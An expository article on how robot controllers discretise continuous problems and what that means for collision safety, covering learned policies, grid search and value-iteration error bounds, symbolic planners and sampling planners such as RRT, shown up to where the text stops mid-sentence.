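# Learned controllers in continuous environments: how they plan, and whether discretisation limits their safety

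## Where a controller makes a continuous problem finite

A controller is the part of a robot or vehicle that turns measurements into commands for the motors. The machine moves through continuous space and time, so a joint can be at any angle within its range. But the controller runs on a computer, which works in finite steps on numbers of finite length, so at some point a finite set of values has to replace a continuous quantity. This is called discretisation, and the spacing between neighbouring values is its resolution.

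Many older planning programs discretise explicitly, for instance by dividing space into cells and searching over them. A learned controller computes its commands with a neural network, which designers train on data instead of writing out rules. Many of these networks output decimal numbers and contain no grid of cells. They may still discretise in other ways, but that isn't necessarily dangerous.

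### An arm, a cup and a box

Take a robot arm with seven joints that must bring its hand to a cup, with a box standing in the way. The state is the set of variables that describe the system at one moment: here seven joint angles and seven joint velocities, plus the position of the box if the box can move. An action is the command the controller sends at one step, such as a target angle for each joint. The dynamics are the rule by which the present state and action produce the next state. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a theoretical study of robots that learn from demonstrations, write the rule as

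x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state, u the action and t the number of the step. States and actions in this formula are lists of real numbers, but time already comes in steps. A policy maps what the controller observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The horizon is the number of steps over which one considers a plan or an error. For an arm that receives 20 commands a second, a five-second reach has a horizon of 100.

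The safe set is the set of states that the system must never leave. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods for enforcing safety, describes it with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the arm, h could start from the smallest distance between the arm and the box, minus some margin. It must also take velocity into account, because an arm 5 mm from the box and moving towards it at one metre per second cannot stop in time.

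### Five places where discretisation can occur

A robot of this kind usually has several stacked controllers. In *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, Zhang and Deng (2026) find that the learned policy nearly always outputs a target position, between 5 and 50 times a second. A joint servo, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, compares that target with the measured position and velocity and converts the error into a torque. Faster loops below the servo set the motor current. For example, in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on touch-trained arm policies, the policy sends seven joint-position targets to the arm's low-level controller. For the board-wiping task, that controller uses the same form of torque law as the servo described above. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has three layers: a slow network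 for language and scenes, a policy that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third network that tracks those targets at 1,000 cycles a second.

The servo matters for safety because it responds the same way to an obstacle as to intended contact. Zhang and Deng point out that its torque grows with the position error until something yields or a limit trips. If the policy places a target one centimetre inside the box, the servo presses the hand against it.

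Discretisation can enter this stack at five places. The first is the state. A planner may divide the possible joint angles into cells, or consider only a finite sample of them. A policy network that takes joint angles as decimal numbers does neither.

A policy can also discretise its actions by choosing each command from a finite set. Some policies built on language models do this by emitting action tokens, symbols from a finite vocabulary that stand for motions. Other policies output the target angles directly as numbers.

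Every robot described so far is controlled in discrete time steps. At 20 commands a second, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 mm between one command and the next. The choice of interval can matter a great deal. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of how changes in hardware set-up affect robot policies, found that policies lost 0.78 of their pooled success when run at a quarter of the rate they were trained at.

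The controller's internal representation, which is whatever it computes from its sensors before it arrives at an action, can also be finite. A camera delivers a finite grid of pixels with finitely many brightness levels. If the box moves by so little that no pixel changes, a policy that relies on the current image alone cannot respond to the movement. The slow layer of Helix 02 passes latents, which are compressed lists of numbers, to the faster policy. Compression loses information, but a short list of real numbers can still vary continuously. The list becomes discrete when the network replaces each piece of it with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook.

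Arithmetic is the last place where a controller makes a continuous problem finite, and no digital controller avoids it. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) starts from the fact that infinitely many real numbers must fit into finitely many bits. With 64 bits there are at most 2^64 distinct values, or roughly 10^19, as an article in American Scientist notes about spreadsheets. According to the textbook chapter *Floating-point numbers*, neighbouring values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) lie 2^(e−d) apart, where d is the number of bits kept for the fraction. The usual 64-bit format has d = 52, so a joint angle between 1 and 2 radians has a spacing of about 2 × 10^−16 radians. At the end of an arm 0.8 m long, that is less than the width of a proton. But neural networks often run in 16-bit formats, and one common format keeps only seven fraction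 bits. The same angle stored directly in that format would have a spacing of 0.0078 radians, or about 6 mm at the hand. Designers can make this effect negligible by rescaling the outputs and doing the final steps at higher precision.

A policy can be continuous in some of these places and discrete in others. For example, a policy that turns camera images into decimal joint targets 20 times a second still uses pixels, time steps and rounded numbers, even though it has no state grid or action tokens.

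### Safety is not a success rate

Ames and colleagues call a system safe with respect to a set if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there, a property known as forward invariance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), which covers controllers with only approximate information about their state, uses the same definition. This is safety in the computer science sense, which requires that bad things never happen, such as the arm touching the box. Computer scientists distinguish it from liveness, which requires that good things eventually happen, such as the arm reaching the cup. An arm that never moves is therefore safe on this definition, provided that nothing moves into it.

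*VLSA* (2025) scores collision avoidance and task success separately. It adds a safety layer to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. In one task, the instruction was to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. Without the layer, the robot hit an obstacle and failed. With it, h fell as the arm approached the obstacle but stayed above zero, and the bowl reached the cabinet.

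Published results more often lead with success rates. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid sorted car parts in two factories with 96% success. The company separately reports that safe completion improved by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. None of these figures is the share of runs in which the robot hit something.

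Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured that gap in simulation. They replayed existing manipulation tasks and checked each run against conditions such as a contact force of at most 200 newtons, a displacement of at most 5 mm for objects the robot was not supposed to move, and a tilt of at most 15 degrees for objects in transport. Fifteen tabletop policies had average success rates above 90%, but each broke at least one condition in 18–28% of its runs. The safest of them succeeded in 97.6% of runs and broke a condition in 18.0%. Fan and colleagues chose the thresholds as proxies and do not claim that they certify physical safety. The 18% is not an injury rate, since violations include events as minor as displacing a salt shaker.

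The same thing happens with robots that navigate buildings. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, added a collision guard to several navigation policies. In the common kind of test, the simulator lets a robot slide along whatever it hits, and the success rate does not count these collisions. The guard left that rate unchanged but raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

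A low collision rate can make a controller look safer than it is. *VLA-Stem* (2026) examined the VLSA safety layer with moving obstacles and found that part of its low collision rate came from runs that failed before the arm had to get past the obstacle.

Even a true safety rate is a weaker guarantee than forward invariance. If a policy leaves the safe set in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is about 63%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a violation would be.

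### How far an error can travel

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. A function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L·‖z − z′‖

for every pair of inputs. Suppose the shoulder joint is off by 0.001 radians and the hand is 0.8 m from the joint's axis. The hand's position changes by at most 0.8 m per radian, so it is off by at most 0.8 mm. The distance to the box has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to how far the arm is displaced: if no part of the arm moves by more than 1 mm, the distance cannot shrink by more than 1 mm. So if the intended path passes the box with 5 mm to spare, an error that displaces the arm by less than 5 mm cannot cause a collision.

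That settles the matter for one step. Over many steps the errors may add up, and how they add up depends on the dynamics. The simplest case has a single number for its state. Let x(t) be the hand's deviation from its intended path in millimetres, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + error.

The number a says how much of the old deviation survives into the next step, and it describes the arm and its controller together. With a constant error e and no deviation at the start, the deviation after t steps is e·(1 − a^t)/(1 − a), or simply e·t when a = 1. An error of 1 mm per step gives:

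| a | after 5 steps | after 10 steps | after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 mm | 15.9 mm | 1,164 mm |

With a = 0.5, the deviation settles at 2 mm and the arm clears the box however long it runs. With a = 1.1, the deviation passes 5 mm at the fifth step and exceeds 1.1 m after 50 steps. A real arm would hit something or reach a joint limit long before then, and the formula would no longer apply. The table is calculated for errors that all point the same way. Errors that alternate in sign would partly cancel, but with a = 1.1 the remainder would still grow by 10% at each step.

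Finer resolution helps much less in the unstable case than in the stable one. With a = 1.1, the deviation passes 5 mm at step 5 if the error is 1 mm, and at step 19 if the error is 0.1 mm. With a = 0.5, the same reduction in error permanently reduces the deviation to 0.2 mm.

The general property behind the first row is incremental stability: two trajectories under slightly different actions stay close, and old differences die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version, in which there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two trajectories x and x′, under actions u and u′, satisfy

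‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

with the sum running over the steps k from 1 to t. The first term is what remains of the difference at the start. The second adds up the differences in action, and each counts for less the longer ago it occurred. If the actions differ by at most e at every step, the sum can never exceed C·e/(1 − ρ). In the scalar example C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, which gives the 2 mm again.

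The scalar case also shows how the two definitions connect. The Lipschitz constant of the map from x to a·x is |a|, and when it is below 1, each step shrinks the distance between any two states. Such systems are called contracting, and *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) notes that contracting systems in discrete time are incrementally stable. This example is linear, and *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) explains that incremental stability is the same as ordinary stability for linear systems. It is a stronger requirement for nonlinear systems such as a robot arm.

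### The argument in premises

The claim that discretisation limits the safety of these machines can be put as four premises:

1. A finite computation about a continuous system needs discretisation.
2. Discretisation leaves errors between the chosen values.
3. Those errors can cause harm.
4. Learned controllers either escape this or they do not.

Unless learned controllers avoid discretisation, it limits their safety as it limits that of other controllers. Avoiding it would give them an advantage over search on a grid.

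The first premise is clearly true of arithmetic but ambiguous for states. In *Continuous → discrete* (2020), part of his textbook on planning, LaValle describes two ways to turn a continuous model into a discrete one, a step he calls a central theme of the subject. Sampling-based planners test a finite selection of positions. Combinatorial planners build a finite structure that represents the original problem exactly, so they find paths without approximation (LaValle, *Combinatorial Motion Planning*, 2020). A finite description of space can therefore be exact, and the second premise is false for such descriptions, except for rounding in the arithmetic.

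The third premise is only that errors *can* cause harm, which is easy to grant. How much they matter depends on their size, the safety margin and whether the system damps or amplifies deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues give the best support for a strong reading of the premise. They note that one could round continuous actions to a finite set and treat imitation as a discrete problem, but the rounding error can then compound exponentially with the horizon. Their result concerns specially constructed worst cases, not the average robot.

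The fourth premise is true whatever the facts are, so we still have to decide which half of it holds. A policy can escape discretisation at one place and not at another, so the argument is valid only if "discretisation" means the same thing in every line. It is invalid if it uses rounding in the sixteenth decimal place to show that discretisation is certain, and a robot that receives a new command only five times a second to show that discretisation is dangerous.

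## Search over a grid of states: its cost and its guarantees

Grid search is the clearest example of a controller that discretises the state. The number of cells affects how much computation the search needs. Its guarantees depend on which details of the continuous state the grid omits.

### From a continuous space to a finite problem

Suppose first that the robot is a single point crossing a table among fixed obstacles. Dartmouth's *Discretizing continuous spaces*, a page of course notes, divides the space into small cells and marks a cell as occupied if an obstacle overlaps it. The centre of each free cell becomes a node in a graph, with an edge between cells that share a side. A search algorithm such as A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next, finds the shortest route through the graph. That route is a staircase, so the program then smooths it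 and makes sure that it reaches the goal. Linköping University's *Path Planning* (2019) describes the general version, in which the nodes are any finite set of waypoints, not necessarily on a regular grid, and the edges are short paths free of obstacles.

The same procedure works for an arm with seven joints. The joint angles define one point in a seven-dimensional space, and the box corresponds to the region of that space where some part of the arm would touch the box.

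A graph is enough if each action has one known outcome, but if outcomes are uncertain, the program needs a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and action fix the cost of a step and the probabilities of the next state. To build one with finitely many states, Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, choose representative points so that every state lies close to one of them, and assign each state to its nearest point, which divides the space into cells. The cost of an action in a cell is its average cost over the states in that cell. The probability of moving from cell i to cell j is the average, over the states in i, of the probability of landing in j. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, use a simpler method,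 sampling costs and transitions at the grid points and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The program can now solve the finite problem by value iteration. It keeps a number J(i) for each cell, the estimated total future cost from there, and repeatedly replaces it with

J(i) ← min over u of [ g(i, u) + β · Σ P(j | i, u) · J(j) ],

where g is the cost of one step, P the transition probability, and the sum runs over all cells j. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With β = 0.99 and 20 commands a second, a cost five seconds away has about 37% of its full weight. Each sweep over the cells shrinks the largest remaining error at least by the factor β. The policy then follows from J: in each cell, take the action that attains the minimum, a step that RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* describes as making the policy greedy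 with respect to the values.

Suppose the cells are 10 mm wide and one action moves the hand 4 mm to the right. If the model uses only the cell's centre, the action takes the hand from 5 mm to 9 mm, which is still in the same cell, so in the model the hand never moves. Averaging over all positions in the cell fixes this. The action carries the hand into the next cell from 40% of those positions, so the model has a transition probability of 0.4 and the correct average speed.

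Even the averaged model gets some probabilities wrong. A hand that has just entered a cell is within the cell's first 4 mm and cannot leave on the next step, but the model gives it a 40% chance of leaving. The true probability depends on how the hand got there. Kara and Yüksel (2023) note in *Q-Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs Under Average Cost Criteria* that the sequence of cells a system passes through is therefore not itself a Markov decision process. They treat it as a process whose state the controller observes only in part.

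### Gaps narrower than a cell

A wall now crosses the table, with an 8 mm opening that runs from 11 mm to 19 mm from the table's edge. The robot is still a point, so it fits through. With 10 mm cells, the cell from 10 to 20 mm overlaps the wall on both sides, so the program marks it as occupied and finds no route. It also finds none with 5 mm cells, because the cells from 10 to 15 mm and from 15 to 20 mm each overlap the wall by 1 mm. With 2.5 mm cells, the two between 12.5 and 17.5 mm are free, and the program finds a route.

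A search over a grid aligned with the opening always misses it if the cells are wider than the opening, and always finds it if they are at most half as wide. At widths in between, the result depends on where the cell boundaries fall.

This error leaves the robot standing in front of a passage it could have used. The robot fails to reach the cup, which is a failure of liveness, but it hits nothing. The opposite convention, which counts a cell as free whenever its centre is free, is dangerous. For example, if a plate 4 mm thick stands between 8 and 12 mm, the 10 mm cells on either side have their centres at 5 and 15 mm, both clear of the plate, and the planned route goes straight through it. At the same resolution, whether the robot collides depends on how the program treats doubtful cells, so a coarse grid can be safe if they all count as occupied. Checking the whole of each edge for collisions,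 not only its endpoints, has the same effect.

In the *Introduction* to a later chapter of his textbook, LaValle (2020) calls an algorithm complete if it either finds a solution or correctly reports that none exists. A search on one fixed grid is not complete, as the 8 mm opening shows. Grid methods can have a weaker property called resolution completeness, which means that if a solution exists, the search will find it at some sufficiently fine resolution. The textbook section *Resolution completeness for ẋ = u* gives the simplest procedure for a point that can move in any direction. The program searches the whole graph for the current time step and, if it finds no solution, halves the step and searches again. As the step shrinks, the staircase paths come arbitrarily close to any solution path, so the program eventually finds one that works, unless no solution exists, in which case it runs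 forever.

This works only if the spacing goes to zero. *Grid resolution issues*, from the same textbook, requires an infinite sequence of sample points that leaves no region of any fixed size empty in the limit. For a robot with more complicated dynamics, the time step and the spacing between actions must both shrink. The graph for a single resolution can then be infinite, so a program that tries to finish one graph before starting the next might never reach the next. *Resolution completeness* describes a search that avoids this by doing a little work on each graph in turn, so that it reaches any given node of any graph after finitely many steps.

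Some applications need the planner to report correctly when no plan exists. *Toward Certifiable Motion Planning* (2021) presents a planner for steerable needles, which bend around obstacles inside the body. Under its stronger definition of resolution completeness, a planner with fine enough resolution must stop in finite time, either with a plan or with a correct report that no "qualified" solution exists. In the table example, if only openings of at least 8 mm count, one search with 4 mm cells can determine whether there is one. Without such a limit, a search that found nothing could always have missed a narrower opening.

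### How much a policy loses on a finite grid

A path search either finds a path or doesn't, but a policy computed from a discretised decision process can be slightly worse than the best one. Saldi and colleagues bound this loss, defined as the extra expected discounted cost, from the worst starting state, of running the grid's policy on the original system. The same bound covers rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

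They assume that the cost of a step has a Lipschitz constant K₁ with respect to the state. The transitions must have a Lipschitz constant K₂, measured in the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Kara and Yüksel show that ordinary Lipschitz dynamics meet this condition: if the next state, for any fixed disturbance, moves by at most K₂ times the change in the present state, the distributions do too. If the state has d dimensions and the grid N points, then

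loss ≤ B · 2c · N^(−1/d),

where c·N^(−1/d) is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and

B = [ τ·K₁/(1 − βK₂) + 2K₁/(1 − β) ] / (1 − β), with τ = (2 + β)βK₂ + (β² + 4β + 2)/(1 − β)².

The bound requires βK₂ < 1. Two starting states a small distance apart may be K₂^t times as far apart after t steps, while the discount multiplies the resulting difference in cost by β^t. The total difference stays finite only if the discount factor shrinks faster than the distance grows, and it is then at most K₁/(1 − βK₂) times the initial distance. In the earlier unstable example, deviations grow by 10% a step, so β = 0.9 is just small enough but β = 0.95 is too large.

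Saldi and colleagues can drop the condition if they measure the change in the transitions by total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. This is a stricter requirement, because without noise two neighbouring states usually lead to two different points, and the total variation between those is at its maximum however close they are. It therefore suits systems with enough random disturbance that neighbouring states lead to similar distributions of outcomes.

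The bound's constants are large. For a state between 0 and 1 with K₁ = K₂ = 1 and β = 0.9, the bound is about 64,600/N. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost is at most 10, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes about 65,000 cells, even with only one dimension. The actual loss may be far smaller, since the bound covers every problem with those constants. However, Saldi and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of problems, no better dependence on N is possible.

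The bound doesn't apply to a collision cost of 1 for touching the box and 0 otherwise, because this cost jumps at the box's surface and no finite K₁ fits it. Replacing the jump with a ramp over the last 5 mm makes K₁ finite, but K₁ is then 200 per metre, and the bound grows in proportion. The bound also limits only the expected cost, which can be low even though a few runs end in a collision.

### Lower bounds for any method that samples

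A cleverer algorithm might need fewer evaluations than a grid, but *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) gives a lower bound on the number needed. In its model, a program can query the cost g(x, u) and the transition density P(y | x, u) at any points, and can use earlier results to choose later queries. It performs exact arithmetic on real numbers and must return a function within ε of the optimal cost at every state. Both g and P are Lipschitz, the state x has n dimensions, and the action u has m.

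The result depends on a mixing condition: whatever the present state and action, there is a common set of states that the system might visit next. The effects of the starting state then wash out quickly. With this condition, the number of questions in the worst case is at least of order

1 / ((1 − β)·ε)^(2n+m),

and without it,

1 / ((1 − β)²·ε)^(2n+m).

The exponent is 2n + m because the transition density is a function of the next state and the current state, which have n dimensions each, and the action, which has m.

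The proof uses an adversary argument. It divides the space of all triples (y, x, u) into cells of side δ and runs the program on a system in which every next state is equally likely. If the program makes too few queries, a large share of the cells remains unqueried. The adversary changes the density only in those cells, adding a small pyramid of height δ/2 where the next state would have a low cost and subtracting one where it would have a high cost. Every answer the program has received is still correct, so it must return the same function for both systems. But the systems' optimal costs differ by an amount of order δ/(1 − β), and one function can be within ε of both only if δ is at most of order (1 − β)ε. The number of cells of that size gives the bound.

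Without mixing, the adversary's change can have a larger effect on the total cost. Chow and Tsitsiklis construct a system with two regions that the state never leaves, one with a cost of 1 per step and the other with no cost. The adversary then adds a small probability of moving from the first region to the second. A system that moves avoids the cost of all later steps, which produces the extra factor of 1 − β. For β = 0.99 and one dimension each of state and action, the bound without mixing is a million times higher, ignoring constant factors.

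Known discretisation methods already achieve both bounds in the number of questions, so grids are close to the best possible for this class of problems. The amount of arithmetic can still be reduced. The 1988 paper starts on a coarse grid, improves the solution until the remaining error is about as large as the discretisation error, and then starts from that solution on a grid with half the spacing. With one state dimension, a sweep takes four times as much work on each finer grid, so the coarser grids together add at most a third to the work on the finest. Chow and Tsitsiklis, in *One-Way Multigrid Algorithms and Their Optimality for a Class of Fixed-Point Problems*, generalise this method and find that it saves a logarithmic factor compared with working on the fine grid throughout, but leaves the exponent unchanged.

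The lower bound concerns values, whereas a robot needs a policy. A remark in the 1989 paper extends the bound to policies by arguing that anyone who has a near-optimal policy also knows its value, so finding the policy must be at least as hard as computing the value. Chow and Tsitsiklis withdrew that argument as insufficient in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007), though they consider the claim itself "most likely to be true". If a system has only one possible action, its optimal policy is known without asking any questions, but determining the value of that policy still takes on the order of 1/((1 − β)ε)^(2n) questions. The theorems therefore do not prove that finding a good policy takes as many questions as computing accurate values.

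The bound also isn't specific to grids. It applies to any method that learns about the system only through samples and has to be accurate at every state of every such system. A learned policy can avoid the bound because it only has to work on one robot, in the situations that robot encounters. But doing without a grid doesn't guarantee that it will work in other states.

### The numbers for a seven-joint arm

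The arm's state consists of seven joint angles and seven joint velocities, so it has 14 dimensions. With 10 cells per dimension, the grid has 10^14 cells. Storing one 8-byte number per cell takes 800 terabytes. If each joint has 10 possible commands, there are 10^7 actions and 10^21 combinations of cell and action. At a billion combinations a second, one sweep of value iteration would take about 32,000 years.

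This grid is also far too coarse. If a joint has a range of 3 radians, each cell spans 0.3 radians, and turning the shoulder by that much moves the hand of a 0.8 m arm by 24 cm. Reducing that movement to 1 cm requires 240 values for the shoulder. Using 240 for every joint gives 4.6 × 10^16 cells for the angles, before velocities are included.

Refining the grid is just as demanding. Under Saldi and colleagues' upper bound, halving the guaranteed loss takes 2^14, or 16,384, times as many cells. Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound has an exponent of 35 for 14 state and 7 action dimensions, so halving ε multiplies the minimum number of queries by 2^35, about 34 billion. Their theorem assumes a smooth transition density, which an arm without noise does not have. It also describes the worst case among systems for which the program is given only Lipschitz constants. Engineers know the equations of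 an arm, and Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a lower exponent when the functions are smoother.

Two things make grids more usable than one would expect from these figures. A path search can ignore velocities and leave them to a later stage, which reduces the coarse grid to 10^7 cells. A* also generates cells only as it reaches them, so it may find a route after visiting a small fraction of them, whereas value iteration updates them all. Nevertheless, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) identifies this exponential growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, as the limit on exact dynamic programming, so people either choose small problems or find ways to make large ones small. Engineers also use grids to check finished controllers, and the number of cells grows in the same way.

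Random sampling is a common alternative to grid search for finding paths. However, *On the Relationship between Classical Grid Search and Probabilistic Roadmaps* found that some forms of grid search performed comparably to the original random method.

### Planning languages with continuous change

Cells are one way to make a continuous problem symbolic. Another is to describe it in a planning language, where each action has preconditions and effects and a general-purpose planner searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. PDDL+ is a planning language that also has processes, which change numbers continuously while a condition holds, and events, which happen the moment their condition becomes true. For the arm, "start moving" is an action, the movement of the hand is a process, and contact with the box is an event. The planner chooses only the actions and their times, since processes and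 events follow from the state of the world.

This makes the language so expressive that no algorithm can decide, for every PDDL+ problem, whether a plan exists, because a real number can hold unlimited information. One can store a counter with value k as the number 2^(−k), so that halving the number adds 1 to the counter and doubling it subtracts 1. Two such counters and a few rules are enough to imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that could decide every PDDL+ problem could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. Many individual PDDL+ problems are still easy to solve.

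Planners such as UPMurphi therefore alternate between discretising and validating. The planner picks a time step, updates every numeric variable once per step, and searches the resulting finite problem. A separate validator then checks the plan against the original continuous description. If the plan fails, the planner chooses a smaller step and starts again.

Suppose the hand starts moving towards the box at 0.5 m/s and decelerates at 0.5 m/s², so after t seconds it has moved 0.5t − 0.25t² metres. The box is 0.2 m away. With a time step of two seconds, the planner computes a position of 0 at both the start and the end and accepts the plan, although the hand would reach 0.25 m in between. The validator uses the formula, finds contact after 0.55 seconds, and rejects the plan. With a time step of one second, the planner would also have found the hand at 0.25 m.

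Here the discretisation is used only to propose plans, which a validator checks against the continuous description. An unsuitable time step can waste effort or hide a plan that exists, but an unsafe plan passes validation only if the validator is faulty or the continuous description is wrong. Failure to find a plan at one resolution does not prove that none exists, and because the problem is undecidable, the loop may never end.

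### Finite abstractions with a stated error

Validation checks one plan at a time, whereas an approximate bisimulation covers all plans at once. It pairs states of the continuous system with states of a finite system that are at most ε away. For every move one system makes from a paired state, the other has a move after which their states are again paired. Matching each move in this way keeps the two systems within ε of each other for as long as they run, so every behaviour of the continuous system corresponds to one of the finite system.

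The standard construction fixes a time step and rounds the state to a grid. Take the scalar system from earlier with an action added, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), and let q be the finite state paired with x. Both receive the same action, and the finite system rounds its result to the nearest grid point, with an error of at most η. If x and q were at most ε apart, then after the step they are at most

|a|·ε + η

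apart. The pairing survives if this is no larger than ε, so the rounding error must satisfy η ≤ (1 − |a|)·ε.

With a = 0.5 and ε = 2 mm, η can be at most 1 mm, so the grid points can be up to 2 mm apart. With a = 1 the condition becomes η ≤ 0, and with a = 1.1 the right-hand side is negative, so no grid is fine enough in either case. The construction therefore needs incremental stability, because the system must shrink existing differences to offset the new rounding error at each step. Rounding the actions as well adds error that must fit within the same tolerance ε, which leaves less for rounding the states.

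Under the general form of incremental stability given earlier, with constants C and ρ, a single step may not shrink a difference, because C can exceed 1. The finite system then has to cover several steps at once. With C = 3 and ρ = 0.9, a difference can be up to 1.05 times its original size after ten steps but at most 0.94 times after eleven, so eleven is the minimum. Even with eleven steps, η can be only about 6% of ε.

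Once the pairing exists, a planner can plan safely by shrinking the safe set by ε and searching the finite system for a plan that stays inside the smaller set. If ε is 2 mm and the finite path stays more than 2 mm from the box, the real hand doesn't touch the box at any time step. Movement between steps needs a further margin. Unlike the bound on expected cost, this guarantee holds for every run, provided the modelled dynamics are correct. But the finite system is still a grid, so its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

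Grids can also be used for unstable systems. One option is to stabilise the system first with an ordinary feedback loop, such as the joint servo, and build the finite system for the two together. Another is to match the systems in one direction only, so that the finite system includes every transition the real one can make but may include others. For each cell and action, the program lists every cell the real system could reach, then looks for a policy that is safe whichever of them occurs. Rounding errors do not accumulate, because the controller measures the state again after every step. Any policy found this way is safe for the continuous system, but the extra transitions can make the search fail even when a safe policy exists.

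### Symbolic search without cells

Symbolic search does not have to discretise the state or time, although all the methods so far do so somewhere. Solvers for real-valued constraints, for example, look for values that satisfy a formula combining logical choices with equations and inequalities over real numbers.

In the table example, the solver takes the condition that the robot crosses the wall at a height y with 11 < y < 19 and returns a value such as 15. It can find a value however narrow the opening is. The same applies to time. Suppose the hand moves at 0.5 m/s and must stop between 301 and 302 mm from its start, so the duration must be between 0.602 and 0.604 seconds. A planner with steps of 0.05 seconds can try 0.60 or 0.65, but neither works. A solver treats the duration as an unknown real number and finds a valid value at once. Some PDDL+ planners pass the whole problem to such a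 solver.

Whether a solver can give an exact answer depends on the formula. For linear constraints, solvers can avoid rounding error by computing with fractions. For polynomial constraints, some algorithms always give the right answer, but the general ones can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Rotating joints introduce sines, and no algorithm can decide every formula containing sines when the variables range over all real numbers.

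The solver dReal handles such functions by allowing a small tolerance, δ, which the user chooses. For variables with bounded ranges, it reports either that the constraints have no solution or that they have one if each is relaxed by δ. It divides the ranges into boxes and discards those that cannot contain a solution. Each test covers every real number in the box, so it cannot miss a solution that lies between the points of a grid. If the constraints describe a collision and dReal finds no solution, no collision exists in the continuous range. If it reports a solution, this may be a near miss that satisfies only the relaxed constraints.

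So a finite computation does not need to discretise the state or the duration of actions, even in symbolic search, though avoiding this takes more computing time. The planner must still choose a maximum number of actions, because the solver works on a formula of finite length. If the solver proves that no plan with at most 10 actions exists, there may still be one with 11. Since PDDL+ is undecidable, no general rule can determine when a planner should stop increasing the maximum.

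## Planning by sampling, with known and with learned models

A grid or a constraint solver has to account for the whole space, which requires far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. A sampling planner checks only a finite number of random points. This still discretises the state, but without a fixed spacing, and the user chooses the number of points. Planners can also sample actions. Many planners that use a learned model draw random action sequences, predict where each would lead, and choose among them.

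### Random roadmaps and trees

To build a probabilistic roadmap (PRM), a program samples random joint positions for the arm. It discards those in which the arm would touch the box and connects each of the others to its neighbours wherever the arm can move between them without a collision. A graph search then finds a route through the roadmap. This suits an arm that has to make many movements among the same obstacles, because every movement can use the same roadmap.

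A rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, grows from the arm's present position. The program draws a random position, finds the nearest node of the tree, and moves a short distance from that node towards the random position. If nothing is in the way, the endpoint becomes a new node. The program repeats this until a node reaches the goal. A node at the edge of a large unexplored region is nearest to many random positions, so the tree spreads quickly into unexplored space. When momentum matters, the program uses a variant called kinodynamic planning, in which it chooses an action at the nearest node and computes from the dynamics where the robot would end up after applying it for a short time.

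*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes two guarantees for sampling-based planners. A planner is probabilistically complete if, whenever a path exists, the probability of not finding one approaches zero as the number of samples grows. It is asymptotically optimal if the cost of its best path approaches the minimum as samples are added.

RRT has only the first property. Karaman and Frazzoli (2010), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that under mild conditions the cost of its best path converges to a value above the optimum. The tree keeps the first connection it makes to each node, so later samples cannot correct an early detour. Their alternative, RRT*, connects each new point through whichever node within some radius gives the lowest-cost path from the start. It then reconnects neighbours through the new point if that lowers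 the cost of their paths. The radius has to shrink as n grows to limit the number of neighbours to check, but not so fast that the planner misses connections it needs. A radius proportional to (log n / n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions, meets both requirements. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, extended the analysis to other sampling planners and found that the optimal versions need at most a constant factor more computation.

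Both guarantees apply in the limit of infinitely many samples. Suppose the table is one metre square and the wall with the 8 mm opening is 20 mm thick. The opening takes up 160 of a million square millimetres, so 10,000 random points all miss it about 20% of the time. The planner then gets through only if a connection between points on opposite sides of the wall passes through the opening. With seven joints, a passage that spans a tenth of each joint's range takes up one ten-millionth of the space. If the planner finds no path, that doesn't prove that none exists, and the same is true of a grid search.

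As with a cautious grid, a missed passage doesn't cause a collision. The safety of the path depends on the collision check for each connection, not on the number of samples.

### Random grids and the curse of dimensionality

Random points could also replace the grid in value iteration. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, draws N random states s₁, …, s_N and repeats the update

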